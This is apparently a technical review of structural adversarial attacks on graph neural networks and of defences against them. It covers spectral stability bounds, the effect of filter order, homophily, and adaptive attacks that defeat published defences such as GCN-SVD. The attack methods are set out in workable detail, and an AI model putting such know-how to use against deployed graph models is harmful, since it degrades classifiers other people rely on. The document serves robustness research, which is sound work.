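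Their extension to networks with several layers also contains an error. The proof bounds the square of a sum by the sum of the squares. The resulting bound fails, for example, for two nodes joined by an edge whose weight falls from 1 to 0.9, with a signal of length 1 that has equal positive values at both nodes. With two layers, the adjacency matrix as the filter and layer weights of 1, the length of the output falls from 1 to 0.81. The squared change is 0.036, but the bound is 0.02. Multiplying the bound by the number of layers corrects it. The error does not affect the formula for a single linear filter.

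### An attack that maximises the average change

Zhang and colleagues base an evasion attack, called Prob-PGD, on the formula. It estimates Q from the node features and looks for the edge changes that maximize the average. The search resembles SPAC's. It uses gradient ascent to adjust a value between 0 and 1 for every possible change, keeps their total within the budget, and then makes the changes with the largest values.

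Like GF-Attack and SPAC, Prob-PGD works without labels or trained weights. It also accounts for the features and for changes in the eigenvectors, the two main omissions in those earlier spectral attacks. It captures the eigenvector changes by comparing the two filter matrices directly.

Zhang and colleagues compared Prob-PGD with random changes and with Wst-PGD, which uses the same kind of gradient search but maximises the worst-case change. They first tested the attacks on six kinds of graph, using the adjacency matrix and the plain Laplacian as filters. Prob-PGD produced the largest overall changes on all six. The budget was 20 edges in graphs with at most 50 nodes, which is large because one of these graphs had only 100 edges.

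They then attacked trained two-layer versions of GCN, SGC and a simplified GIN, which adds up neighbours' values without dividing by degrees. The models classified molecules (MUTAG), proteins (ENZYMES) and papers (Cora). Prob-PGD moved the output furthest in all nine combinations of model and dataset, and lowered accuracy most in eight. On MUTAG, GCN's accuracy fell from 70.0% to 42.9% under Prob-PGD, but only to 69.2% under Wst-PGD.

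The budget for the molecules is unclear, since the main text gives it as 5% of the number of edges and the appendix as 5% of the square of the number of nodes. For a molecule with 18 atoms and 20 bonds, the first definition allows one change and the second allows 16.

On Cora, the attack did little harm to GCN. After 1,000 changes, equal to 18% of the edges, accuracy had dropped from 80.1% to 77.9%, compared with 78.3% for random changes. In the earlier experiments by Lin and colleagues, SPAC raised a GCN's error on Cora by 3.6 points with a budget of only 5%. The setups differ, but Prob-PGD's more complete measure of the change evidently doesn't guarantee a stronger attack. Zhang and colleagues did not compare Prob-PGD with SPAC, DICE or any attack that uses the classification loss.

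A follow-up, *Stability Analysis of Signed Graphs under Structural Perturbations* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026), extends the analysis to graphs with positive and negative edges, such as friendships and hostilities. In these graphs, an attacker can reverse an edge's sign as well as add or delete edges. Reversing the sign changes the edge's entry in the signed adjacency matrix by 2, while adding or deleting the edge changes it by 1, so the edge's own contribution to the average squared change is four times as large. Zhang and Zhang tested the resulting attack on an artificial graph and two real networks, changing up to 5% of the edges. It changed the output more than choosing edges at random or by two simple rules, and it caused the largest loss of accuracy in predicting the signs of edges.

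### Large changes in the output and small changes in accuracy

The predicted class is the one with the highest score, so a small change in the scores can alter the prediction and a large change can leave it the same. If two classes score 2.0 and 1.9, lowering the first by 0.06 and raising the second by 0.06 reverses their order. If they score 5 and 1, adding 10 to both does not change the prediction. A bound on the output can guarantee a node's class only when combined with the trained weights and the node's margin, which is the gap between its two highest scores.

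The results of Zhang and colleagues show how much this matters. The first number in each cell is the distance by which the attack moved the model's output, and the second is the loss of accuracy in percentage points:

| Model and data | Random changes | Wst-PGD | Prob-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, MUTAG | 2.24 / −3.2 | 1.95 / 0.8 | 3.09 / 27.1 |
| GIN, MUTAG | 28.6 / 12.4 | 37.5 / 6.6 | 96.3 / 6.3 |
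| GCN, Cora | 93 / 1.8 | 97 / 1.6 | 106 / 2.2 |
| GIN, Cora | 974 / 3.2 | 16,901 / 1.2 | 43,565 / 18.3 |

For GIN on Cora, Wst-PGD moved the output 17 times as far as random changes did but reduced accuracy less. For GIN on MUTAG, Prob-PGD moved the output more than three times as far as random changes did but reduced accuracy only half as much. Random changes made GCN more accurate on MUTAG. The MUTAG figures are noisy because the test set contains only about 38 molecules, but GIN shows the same pattern on Cora.

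One possible reason is that these distances add up the changes at all nodes. Prob-PGD favours edges that meet at the same node, so it may move a few nodes very far and leave most others unmoved. An attacker who wants a high error rate would do better to move many nodes just across a class boundary. An attack on a single node may need only a small change in the total.

The direction of the change also matters. Zhang and colleagues use their formula to explain why DICE works. In a graph with two communities, where nodes have similar features within a community and opposite features across communities, the effects of deleting an edge to a node's own community and adding one to the other reinforce each other. However, the formula contains only products of two σ's, so reversing every addition and deletion gives the same value. It therefore predicts equal harm from adding edges within communities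 and deleting those between them, which increases homophily and should usually help a GCN.

Zhang and Zhang's signed attack is a real example. On their artificial graph, it tended to make relations within each community positive and relations between communities negative. This strengthened the existing structure, but the output still changed a lot.

All these results keep the trained weights fixed, so they don't cover poisoning. For evasion, the direct test of the slope view would be to attack models that differ only in filter slope. Kenlay and colleagues used one filter throughout, and Zhang and colleagues compared attacks rather than slopes. Gama and colleagues varied the slope but did not test the models under attack.

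## Does a higher filter order make a model easier to perturb?

A higher filter order does not necessarily make a model easier to perturb. EvenNet and GPRGNN reach up to ten hops and withstand Metattack better than a two-layer GCN, and one defence works by extending a model's reach. The filter's slope suggests a different result. The filter Âᴷ has the response λᴷ, whose steepest slope between −1 and 1 is K, so if slope decided how far an attack can move a filter's output, every extra hop should make a model easier to perturb.

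Experiments on this question vary three things: the filter order the attacker assumes when choosing edges, the filter order of the attacked model, and whether that model is linear. Results for one do not carry over to the others.

### Why the bound grows with the order

Let E = Â′ − Â be the change that an attack makes to the normalised adjacency matrix. The change in Âᴷ is then a sum of K terms:

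Â′ᴷ − Âᴷ = Σ Â′ʲ E Âᴷ⁻¹⁻ʲ, for j from 0 to K − 1.

For K = 2 the terms are EÂ and Â′E. In each term, the signal meets the changed edges at a different step. Neither Â nor Â′ can stretch a signal, because their eigenvalues lie between −1 and 1, so each term has a norm of at most ‖E‖. Adding them up gives

‖Â′ᴷ − Âᴷ‖ ≤ K‖E‖.

When a three-node path becomes a triangle, ‖E‖ is 0.64. The change in Â² has a norm of 0.75, which is larger than ‖E‖ but well below the bound of 1.27.

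The bound is usually loose because it assumes the steepest slope everywhere. If an attack moves an eigenvalue λ by a small amount, λᴷ changes by Kλᴷ⁻¹ times that amount:

| λ | K = 1 | K = 5 | K = 10 | K = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1 | 4.8 | 9.1 | 16.5 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.02 | 0.00004 |

The full factor K applies only at λ = 1 and λ = −1. Every graph has the eigenvalue 1, whichever edges the attacker changes, and −1 occurs only if some component of the graph is bipartite. For the other eigenvalues, sensitivity first rises with K and then falls, because the filter eventually suppresses the corresponding frequency. It peaks near K = 10 for λ = 0.9 and near K = 100 for λ = 0.99. A higher order therefore makes a filter more sensitive mainly at the lowest frequencies, which contain most of the class information in citation networks.

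### Edges within and between communities

Two small examples show how much depends on the edge. Both use S, the matrix with self-loops from GCN and SGC. In the first, the path of three nodes again becomes a triangle. The second starts with two separate pairs of nodes, and the attacker joins one node of each pair, which produces a path of four nodes. The norm of the change in Sᴷ is:

| | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 5 | K = 10 |
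|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path becomes triangle | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Two pairs become one path | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.96 |

At K = 1 the two attacks look almost equally strong. In the first example, more steps reduce the change to a fifth, because Sᴷ soon passes little besides the lowest-frequency component, which the new edge hardly alters. In the second, more steps nearly double the change. Before the attack, the signal that is positive on one pair and negative on the other has eigenvalue 1, so it passes through any number of steps unchanged. After an edge joins the pairs, the corresponding eigenvalue is 0.73, and ten steps leave only 4% of the signal.

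These two graphs are extreme cases, but the same contrast applies to larger graphs. An edge between two weakly connected communities affects eigenvalues close to 1, where sensitivity keeps growing up to large K. Attacks like Metattack mostly add edges between classes, which tend to be the edges for which a high order is a disadvantage.

The growth with K also has a limit. Let ρ be the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues of S and S′ other than 1. For two eigenvalues a and b, the ratio of aᴷ − bᴷ to a − b is

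aᴷ⁻¹ + aᴷ⁻²b + … + bᴷ⁻¹.

If at least one of the two is no larger than ρ in absolute value, this sum is at most 1 + ρ + ρ² + … = 1/(1 − ρ). If both equal 1, the pair contributes nothing to the change in the filter. The argument that gave the Frobenius bound for Lipschitz filters now gives

‖S′ᴷ − Sᴷ‖_F ≤ ‖S′ − S‖_F / (1 − ρ)

for every K. On a well-mixed graph with ρ = 0.5, the change in the filter can never exceed twice the change in the matrix. With ρ = 0.99 the factor is 100, so for the orders that people use in practice, K is the better bound on graphs with clearly separated communities.

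### Bounds for SGC and GCN

Kenlay, Thanou and Dong (2020), in *On the Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks under Edge Rewiring*, extend the K‖E‖ bound to trained models. They consider an attacker who rewires edges in pairs, deleting (u, v) and (u′, v′) and adding (u, u′) and (v, v′), which leaves every degree the same. Suppose there are m features, each scaled to length one. If E is now the change in S, the class scores of SGC before the softmax change by at most

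√m · K · ‖E‖ · ‖Θ‖,

measured in the Frobenius norm. For a GCN with L layers and m features in each, the bound is

√m · L · ‖E‖ · ‖Θ₁‖ · … · ‖Θ_L‖.

The factor √m is the total length of the features. The factor L appears because each layer uses the changed matrix and so adds new error to the error from the previous layer. Only the weights can enlarge an existing error, because S and ReLU cannot increase its size.

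Kenlay and colleagues also bound ‖E‖ itself. If R is the number of rewirings at a node, d is its degree, and δ is the smallest degree among the nodes that it loses or gains as neighbours, then ‖E‖ is at most the largest value, over all nodes, of

2R / √((d + 1)(δ + 1)).

If every node has degree 4, the bound on ‖E‖ for a single rewiring is 2/5 = 0.4, which is exactly the norm of E in this case. Any looseness in the final bound must then come from the factor K and the weights. At K = 5, the product K‖E‖ reaches 2, the largest possible difference between two filters with eigenvalues between −1 and 1, so the bound is no longer informative. Kenlay and colleagues suspect that their bounds are loose in practice.

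For an SGC and a GCN of equal reach, the two bounds differ only in their weight terms. Removing ReLU from the GCN would not change its bound, so the theory is no reason to expect a nonlinear model to be safer. Each additional GCN layer also multiplies the bound by the norm of another weight matrix. If each matrix has norm 2, the factor multiplying √m‖E‖ is 8 for two layers and 64 for four. For an SGC with one matrix of norm 2, it is 4 for K = 2 and 8 for K = 4.

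The later average-case bound of Zhang and colleagues depends on depth in a similar way. It bounds the squared change by a sum that includes a worst-case term multiplied by L − 1. With the missing factor of L restored, the squared change can grow like L², so the change itself can again grow in proportion to the number of layers. Like the bounds for single filters, these multi-layer bounds cover only evasion.

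### The order that the attacker assumes

GF-Attack ranks edges by the sum of (λ + 1)²ᴷ over the 128 smallest eigenvalues of Â, so the attacker has to choose the order K without knowing how many layers the victim has. To test how much a wrong guess matters, Chang and colleagues (2019) attacked GCNs and SGCs with two to five layers on Citeseer, varying K. Every order did some damage to every model, and order 5 was usually the most effective, even when the victim had fewer layers.

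Chang and colleagues conclude that a higher-order filter contains more information and helps the attacker against simpler models. This result concerns the filter used in the attacker's score, so it is not evidence that higher-order victim models are weaker. It does weaken the idea that an attack has to match the victim's filter, since a score based on a different filter often worked better than one based on the victim's own.

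In the 2021 version, Chang and colleagues give a theoretical reason for assuming a large K. If all 128 eigenvalues are negative, every λ + 1 is between 0 and 1, so the score shrinks as K grows, and the score for K = 5 is a lower bound on the score for K = 2. They infer that an attacker who maximises the score for a large K also attacks lower-order models effectively.

A high lower bound does guarantee a certain score, but another edge may score higher. Suppose that only two eigenvalues matter and that the attacker can choose between two edges:

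| | Eigenvalues after the attack | Score for K = 2 | Score for K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge A | −0.45 and −0.9 | 0.092 | 0.0025 |
| Edge B | −0.5 and −0.5 | 0.125 | 0.0020 |

An attacker who assumes K = 5 chooses edge A, although edge B is better against a second-order filter. As K grows, the largest of the 128 eigenvalues increasingly dominates the score. This may lead the attacker to choose more harmful edges in practice, but the theorem doesn't explain why it would. The guarantee also weakens quickly as K grows, since an eigenvalue of −0.5 contributes 0.06 for K = 2 and 0.001 for K = 5.

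### Victims with a longer reach

The 2021 version also includes a test of GF-Attack on DeepWalk with different window sizes. DeepWalk trains on random walks, and its window size determines how many steps apart two nodes can be and still influence each other. Its filter averages the powers of the random-walk matrix up to the window size. On Citeseer, GF-Attack did more damage as the window grew from 2 to 5. Chang and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of distant nodes that take part in training.

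LINE, which corresponds to a window of 1, doesn't fit this trend. In the 2019 results, it lost more accuracy than DeepWalk on all three citation networks, for example 22.1 points compared with 12.5 on Citeseer. In the 2021 results, it lost more than DeepWalk only on Pubmed. Both methods ignore the node features, so the trend may not apply to graph neural networks.

ChebNet gives no clearer answer. With two layers of order 2, it reaches four hops, while a two-layer GCN reaches two. These were the losses of accuracy under GF-Attack in 2021, in percentage points:

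| | Cora, poisoning | Citeseer, poisoning | Pubmed, poisoning | Cora, evasion | Citeseer, evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 5.56 | 8.47 | 7.06 | 4.76 | 4.14 |
| ChebNet | 9.10 | 8.06 | 7.64 | 4.54 | 4.96 |

ChebNet lost more in three of the five comparisons, but the difference was larger than one point only on Cora under poisoning. The two models also differ in how much training can change their filters.

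In the DICE test on Pubmed by Yan and colleagues, the models with higher-order filters were more robust. At a budget of 20%, the GCN lost 23.8% of its clean accuracy, and GAT, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, lost 21.7%. BernNet and JacobiConv, which both learn polynomial filters, lost 7.9% and 7.7%, and the quadratic filter bank lost 4.5%.

BernNet and JacobiConv did better than GCN despite their higher order, which suggests that a high order is not a serious weakness in itself. But order can't explain their advantage either, because the quadratic model did better still. A filter with learned coefficients can give distant hops little weight, so its nominal order may be a poor indicator of its sensitivity. For a polynomial with coefficients θₖ, the bound of Kenlay and colleagues replaces K with Σ k|θₖ|. For a filter of order 10 whose coefficients are 0.5 for k = 0, 0.4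 for k = 1 and 0.01 for each later hop, this sum is 0.94, slightly less than the 1 for a single multiplication by Â.

### SGC against GCN

In their depth experiment of 2019, Chang and colleagues report that SGC always suffered more than GCN, and they conjecture that the nonlinearities make GCN more robust. Their main results do not support the word "always". Each cell gives the loss of accuracy under GF-Attack, first for GCN and then for SGC:

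| | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 paper | 7.60 / 9.73 | 7.78 / 6.19 | 7.96 / 7.20 |
| 2021 version, poisoning | 5.56 / 7.09 | 8.47 / 9.04 | 7.06 / 7.20 |
| 2021 version, evasion | 4.76 / 5.23 | 4.14 / 5.33 | – |

In 2019, SGC lost more on Cora and less on the other two networks. Across all five attackers in that comparison, it lost more in only 6 of 15 cases. In 2021 it lost more in all 25 cases, though often by a tiny margin. Chang and colleagues softened their claim to "most of the settings".

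The depth experiment used Citeseer, where the main results of 2019 show the opposite. The choice of measure may explain the disagreement. The attack reduced SGC's node classification accuracy from 69.7% to 63.5% and GCN's from 72.5% to 64.7%, so SGC lost less accuracy but was still less accurate than GCN after the attack.

A separate experiment by the same group shows no difference. In their one-edge Nettack test of GCN-LFR, Chang and colleagues also attacked SGC. Besides the citation networks, they used a network of co-authors in computer science (Coauthor CS) and one of products that people buy together (Amazon Photo). Out of 40 targets per dataset, the undefended models still classified these numbers correctly:

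| | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed | Coauthor CS | Amazon Photo | Total of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 14 | 17 | 18 | 26 | 20 | 95 |
| SGC | 17 | 19 | 12 | 24 | 22 | 94 |

SGC did better than GCN on three datasets and worse on two, and their totals over all 200 targets differ by one node. This is surprising, because Nettack chooses its edges with a linearised two-layer GCN, which is practically an SGC of order 2. The attack should therefore work better against SGC than against GCN, but it did almost equally well against both.

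GCNII, a variant of GCN that stays trainable with many layers, classified 108 of its 200 targets correctly in the same experiment. Depth therefore doesn't necessarily make a model more fragile. But GCNII also feeds the original features into every layer, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of depth. When Nettack could change several edges per target, GCNII's accuracy fell to 6–17%.

A nonlinearity can hide the change an attack makes to a filter's output, so the attack that changes the filter's output more may change the network's output less. Zhang and colleagues claim that, for a one-layer network with a function such as ReLU, a larger expected change in the filter's output always means an equal or larger expected change in the network's output, but this is false in general. If one attack raises a node's filtered value from −5 to −1 and another raises a different node's value from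 1 to 2, the first changes the filter's output four times as much. Only the second changes the network's output, because ReLU turns both −5 and −1 into zero. An attacker who knows which units are active can avoid those that would hide the change.

### Graph powering as a defence

Jin, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Power up! Robust Graph Convolutional Network via Graph Powering*, argue that a model should look beyond direct neighbours to become more robust. Chang, the designer of GF-Attack, is one of the authors. Their operator of order r is

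θ₀I + θ₁A₁ + … + θᵣAᵣ,

where Aₖ has a 1 for two nodes if the shortest path between them has exactly k edges, and a 0 otherwise. The coefficients θₖ are learned.

This differs from taking powers of the adjacency matrix, which count walks. A walk can go back and forth along the same edge, so the centre of a star with 20 leaves has 20 two-step walks back to itself. Higher powers therefore give increasing weight to well-connected nodes. Jin and colleagues warn that such powers may even make the spectrum more sensitive to changes. Their argument for longer reach therefore doesn't support SGC, because its filter is a power of S.

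Their theorem concerns random graphs with two equally large communities. Let ξ₁ be the average degree, and let ξ₂ be a node's expected number of neighbours in its own community minus its expected number in the other, so that ξ₂ = ξ₁(2h − 1) for homophily h. If ξ₂² is larger than ξ₁, the two largest eigenvalues of the operator grow like ξ₁ʳ and ξ₂ʳ, and their eigenvectors reveal the communities. The remaining eigenvalues grow more slowly, roughly like ξ₁ to the power r/2.

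A graph in which every node has 20 neighbours shows what this adds to ordinary powers of Â. If the homophily is the same at every node, the label signal has the eigenvalue 2h − 1. The noise in such a random graph has eigenvalues up to about 2√19/20 = 0.44. If the label signal and the strongest noise component start out equal, their ratio after K multiplications by Â is:

| Homophily | Label eigenvalue | K = 2 | K = 10 |
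|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 3.4 | 430 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.9 | 24 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.84 | 0.42 |

As long as the labels have the larger eigenvalue, a higher order increases their lead, even on the attacked graph. But once an attack has lowered the homophily to 0.7, a higher order makes things worse. The distance-based operator should still work at that level, because ξ₂ is 8 and 8² is larger than 20.

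However, the theorem applies only to enormous graphs, because the number of nodes must exceed ξ₁ to the power 4r, which is 26 billion for ξ₁ = 20 and r = 2. Cora has an average degree just below 4, so order 2 would still require tens of thousands of nodes, but Cora has only 2,708. The theorem also covers only random edges, not edges that an attacker chooses. Jin and colleagues ran their experiments on random graphs with 4,000 nodes and values of ξ₂²/ξ₁ between 0.58 and 0.91, which violate the theorem's condition. Their model still did better than the alternatives in those experiments, so the theorem cannot explain its success there.

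A filter that reaches more hops does not necessarily dilute a false edge. Suppose a target and its false neighbour each have four genuine neighbours, and the graph has no short cycles. One of the target's five direct neighbours, or 20%, is then false. Within two hops, the target reaches 16 nodes through its genuine edges and five through the false one, so the false share is 5 of 21, or 24%. If the false neighbour has 20 genuine neighbours instead of four, the share rises to 57%. Jin and colleagues suggest the same mechanism to explain why their defence helped less on Pubmed, where an attacker can link a node to a hub, bringing in many irrelevant nodes.

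### What the powering experiments test

Jin and colleagues use graph powering in two models. The first, r-GCN, is an ordinary GCN trained to classify the training nodes correctly both on the original graph and on denser graphs that connect every node to all nodes within two, three or more hops. The second, the variable power network (VPN), replaces the matrix in each GCN layer with the distance-based operator.

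Jin and colleagues trained on clean graphs and tested on attacked ones, using DICE, two versions of Metattack and two attacks by Bojchevski and Günnemann. Both models were generally more accurate than the baselines under attack, with a larger advantage on Cora and Citeseer than on Pubmed. They were also slightly more accurate than a GCN on the clean citation networks, VPN by 0.8 to 1.4 points. A GCN that simply used powers of its usual matrix was less accurate than the standard version on Cora and Pubmed. When the researchers varied the order, they found that values from 2 to 4 were enough.

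Some of these attacks test defences poorly under evasion. Metattack, for example, does most of its harm by corrupting training, so a defence has little damage to prevent when the model was trained on clean data.

VPN also prunes the graph by deleting edges between nodes whose features are too far apart, with a stricter threshold near well-connected nodes. GCN-Jaccard defends a model by the same kind of pruning without any higher-order terms, so VPN's results can't show whether its robustness comes from the pruning or the higher-order terms. r-GCN is a cleaner test because it changes the training but not the filter. Its advantage suggests that training on several related graphs helps, which may also be true for GCN-LFR.

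The learned coefficients raise a further doubt about VPN. On Citeseer, θ₂ and θ₃ were both about 0.003, and Jin and colleagues note that the network gives more weight to closer neighbours. Unless θ₁ was also very small, the trained operator was almost first-order.

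## Is the robustness spectral, and does it survive stronger attacks?

VPN's pruning deletes edges between dissimilar nodes, which in a homophilic graph mostly belong to different classes. This suggests a non-spectral explanation, in which attacks do harm by lowering homophily and defences work if they limit the effects. Lei and colleagues credit Zhu and colleagues with first linking structural attacks to homophily, and write that existing attacks tend to make homophilic graphs more heterophilic, which degrades networks with low-pass filters.

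### Why edges between classes do the damage

A small model illustrates the mechanism. Nodes of one class have the value +1 and nodes of the other have −1. The classifier averages each node's value with those of its neighbours and predicts the class from the sign. A target of the first class has four neighbours, three of them from its own class, so its average is (1 + 3 − 1)/5 = 0.6. Changing one edge gives:

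| Change | New average |
|---|---|
| Add an edge to the other class | 0.33 |
| Delete an edge within the class | 0.50 |
| Add an edge within the class | 0.67 |
| Delete the edge to the other class | 1.00 |

Only the two changes that lower homophily reduce the average, and adding an edge reduces it more than deleting one. This fits Metattack's tendency to add edges between classes.

The result assumes that a node's class determines its features and that the classifier tends to assign neighbours the same class. If some nodes of the first class have the feature value −1, connecting the target to one of them does just as much harm without lowering homophily. If the classifier learned the opposite rule on a heterophilic graph, the harmful changes are the ones that raise homophily.

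Keeping a node's own value separate from the average limits the damage. Suppose that all four neighbours belong to the target's class and the attacker adds m edges to the other class. The joint average is (5 − m)/(5 + m), which turns negative at the sixth added edge. A model that instead adds the node's own value to the average of its neighbours computes

1 + (4 − m)/(4 + m) = 8/(4 + m),

which stays positive for any m. This protection requires informative features: if the target's own value is 0, the fifth added edge changes the prediction.

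EvenNet and Mid-GCN both have such a separate route, but it doesn't fully separate homophily from the spectrum, because in a polynomial filter the route is a multiple of the identity matrix, which adds a constant to the frequency response.

### One event, two descriptions

For the labels, a loss of homophily is equivalent to a spectral change. Take a graph with two classes in which every node has degree d, and let y be 1 in one class and −1 in the other. Each edge between classes adds 4/d to yᵀLy, and edges within a class add nothing. The graph has Nd/2 edges, and a share 1 − h of them join different classes, so yᵀLy is 2N(1 − h). Dividing by the squared length of y, which is N, gives the average label frequency of 2(1 − h) from Lei and colleagues' theorem. An attack that lowers homophily by 0.1 therefore raises this frequency by 0.2.

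The two explanations differ over the rest of the spectrum. The degree-preserving rewiring studied by Kenlay and colleagues can separate them. It deletes the edges (u, v) and (u′, v′) and adds (u, u′) and (v, v′). If every node has degree d and f is an eigenvector of Â of length one, the eigenvalue changes to first order by

(2/d)(f_u − f_v′)(f_u′ − f_v).

If all four nodes belong to the same class, the swap usually changes some eigenvalues but leaves homophily unchanged. If u and v belong to one class and u′ and v′ to the other, both new edges join different classes. The norm of the change in Â is 2/d in both cases.

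An experiment could apply many swaps of each kind, chosen so that both attacked graphs have the same spectral distance from the original. If spectral change causes the harm, accuracy should fall by a similar amount on both graphs. If lost homophily causes it, only the swaps between classes should lower accuracy. The reverse test keeps the spectrum fixed by making two papers on different topics exchange all their citations, which preserves every eigenvalue but usually lowers homophily.

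Published attacks allow a rougher comparison. In *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023) attacked a trained GCN on Citeseer with a budget of 25%. DICE, which lowers homophily with every change, reduced accuracy from 73.4% to 68.8%. PGD, which follows the gradients of the trained model, reduced it to 46.4%. An attack with the same budget can't lower overall homophily much more than DICE does, so overall homophily doesn't explain the difference. Homophily around individual nodes might still explain it, because PGD can concentrate its changes on the test nodes, which made up a tenth of the graph.

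### Seven defences under adaptive attack

Most published tests of robust graph networks use attacks computed for a plain GCN and then applied to the defence. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) examines attacks by someone who knows the defence. The researchers sorted 49 published defences by strategy and selected seven before running any experiments, usually the most cited of each type.

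Four of the seven are GCN-Jaccard, GCN-SVD, Pro-GNN and GNNGuard. The others are:

- RGCN, which represents each node by a probability distribution;
- GRAND, which trains on randomly altered features;
- Soft-Median-GDC, which replaces the average over neighbours with a smooth version of the median.

Mujkanovic and colleagues designed separate attacks for each defence, assuming an attacker who knew the model, its parameters, the data and every defensive measure. They tested evasion and poisoning attacks, both targeted and non-targeted, on Cora-ML and Citeseer, and counted only the strongest attack at each budget. They also tuned the defences and the GCN for robustness, so that poor settings would not disadvantage any model.

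Adaptive attacks often require changing how the gradient is calculated. GNNGuard, for example, discards edges between nodes whose similarity falls below a hard threshold, which blocks the gradient for those edges. The researchers rearranged the calculation so that the attack still received a gradient for them, then tested the perturbed graph on the unmodified defence.

They measured robustness over a range of attack budgets. For non-targeted attacks, the score was the area between the model's accuracy curve and the accuracy of a network that ignores the edges. For targeted attacks, it was the area under the accuracy curve. Compared with attacks transferred from a GCN, adaptive attacks reduced these scores by 40% on average, and the reduction was statistically significant in 85% of cases. Almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended GCN under non-targeted attacks. GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC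 kept an advantage in some settings, but a smaller one than their original papers reported.

An attack gives only an upper limit on robustness, since a stronger attack may exist. Mujkanovic and colleagues think this limit is probably tighter for the GCN, because several research groups had already developed attacks for it. The defences' remaining advantages over the GCN may therefore be overestimated.

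### How the attack defeats GCN-SVD

GCN-SVD did worst. On Cora-ML, its accuracy fell to 24% and 9% in the two non-targeted settings, where the attacker could change 2.5% of the edges for poisoning and 5% for evasion. Guessing at random among the seven classes would give about 14%.

The defence removes changes that its low-rank approximation can't represent, so the attacker has to find edges that survive it. Let P be the projection onto the leading eigenvectors that the defence keeps. Mujkanovic and colleagues give each possible edge the weight

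Wᵢⱼ = (Pᵢᵢ + Pⱼⱼ)/2,

which estimates how much of the edge will remain. They then approximate the low-rank version of the attacked graph by the low-rank version of the clean graph plus the changed edges, each multiplied by its weight. This avoids differentiating through the decomposition, whose gradients are unstable.

For a star with 20 leaves, projecting onto the two leading components gives Pᵢᵢ = 1 for the centre and 0.05 for each leaf. If a graph contains several such stars, an edge between two centres survives the projection with a weight of 1, while an edge between two leaves has a weight of 0.05. The successful attacks on GCN-SVD did connect nodes with very high degrees.

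Entezari and colleagues based GCN-SVD on their finding that Nettack mainly changes small singular values, but the adaptive attacks on this defence strongly changed the large ones. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that effective attacks on an ordinary GCN can do so too. They call large singular values low frequencies, although such values can belong to either end of the spectrum.

The attack also shows that the loss of homophily can't be the whole explanation. It did far more damage, even though the node pairs it changed belonged to the same class more often than the pairs changed in attacks on a GCN. Attacks on GNNGuard and Soft-Median-GDC also changed same-class pairs more often, but those results are harder to interpret because these attacks deleted more edges. Deleting an edge within a class counts as changing a same-class pair, although it lowers the graph's homophily.

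### What this means for the newer spectral models

EvenNet, Mid-GCN, GCN-LFR and Fix-GCN were not among the seven defences that Mujkanovic and colleagues attacked, though GCN-LFR appears in the survey of 49. The robustness results in the papers that introduced these models come from attacks such as Metattack, Nettack and DICE, none of them optimised against the model's own filter. These results therefore don't show how the models would perform against an attacker who knows that filter.

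EvenNet, Mid-GCN and Fix-GCN should be easier to attack adaptively than GCN-SVD. They combine powers of Â with ordinary neural network layers, so an attacker can calculate gradients for every possible edge without replacing any part of the model. GCN-LFR makes its final predictions with a plain GCN, so the usual evasion attacks apply directly to its trained weights. Poisoning it is harder because the attacker has to account for the eigenvectors used in training.

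Mujkanovic and colleagues published the attacked graphs from their study as a preliminary test for new defences. A model that fails on one of them isn't robust, but passing doesn't prove that a model is robust. GCN-SVD would partly pass if the collection left out the graphs computed to attack it.

GPRGNN shares most of EvenNet's design, so its results give some indication of how EvenNet would fare under a stronger attack. Gosch and colleagues attacked GPRGNN with PR-BCD, a gradient-based evasion attack that searches random blocks of possible edges to save memory. With a budget of 25% on Cora, the accuracy of a normally trained GPRGNN fell from 81.8% to 52.0%, and that of a GCN fell from 79.9% to 44.1%. GPRGNN was still 7.9 points more accurate than the GCN, but neither its learnable filter nor its separate route for a node's own features prevented a large loss. EvenNet might do better or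 worse, since it has no odd hops.

### A flaw in earlier tests of adversarial training

One can also train a model under attack and examine the filter it learns, rather than choosing a robust filter in advance. In each step of adversarial training, an attacker changes the graph to maximise the current model's loss, and the model then updates its weights to reduce the loss on the attacked graph. Training continues until performance on attacked validation nodes stops improving.

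Gosch and colleagues found that earlier studies of adversarial training tested it in a setting with a trivial solution. In transductive node classification, the training graph already contains the test nodes, so a model could store the clean graph and use it in place of any attacked version. No evasion attack would then change its predictions. Such a model has learned nothing about resisting attacks on new data, yet Gosch and colleagues prove that it is an optimal solution to the adversarial training problem if the model without the stored graph has the lowest possible error on the clean graph.

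The actual models did not store the graph, but self-training had a similar effect. In self-training, a first model predicts labels for the unlabelled nodes, and a second model trains on both these "pseudo-labels" and the true labels. In the transductive setting, the first model uses the clean graph to label the test nodes. The second model can then memorise which features belong to which pseudo-label and make little use of the edges.

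Gosch and colleagues demonstrated this by training GPRGNN on Cora with self-training and a very strong attacker. Even when the test attacks could change as many edges as the graph contained, accuracy fell only from 82.0% to between 80.6% and 81.7%. In a separate test on a GCN, self-training alone produced most of the robustness that Xu and colleagues had attributed to adversarial training. Without self-training, adversarial training sometimes made the GCN less robust.

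The memorisation argument applies only to evasion, because under poisoning the model has no clean graph to memorise. Results such as EvenNet's accuracy under Metattack therefore don't have this flaw.

### Accuracy on nodes absent from training

To avoid the flaw, Gosch and colleagues removed the validation and test nodes from the training graph and added them only for evaluation. On most datasets, they used 20 labelled training nodes per class and tested on 10% of all nodes. The models could still use self-training, but the pseudo-labels no longer contained any information about the test nodes.

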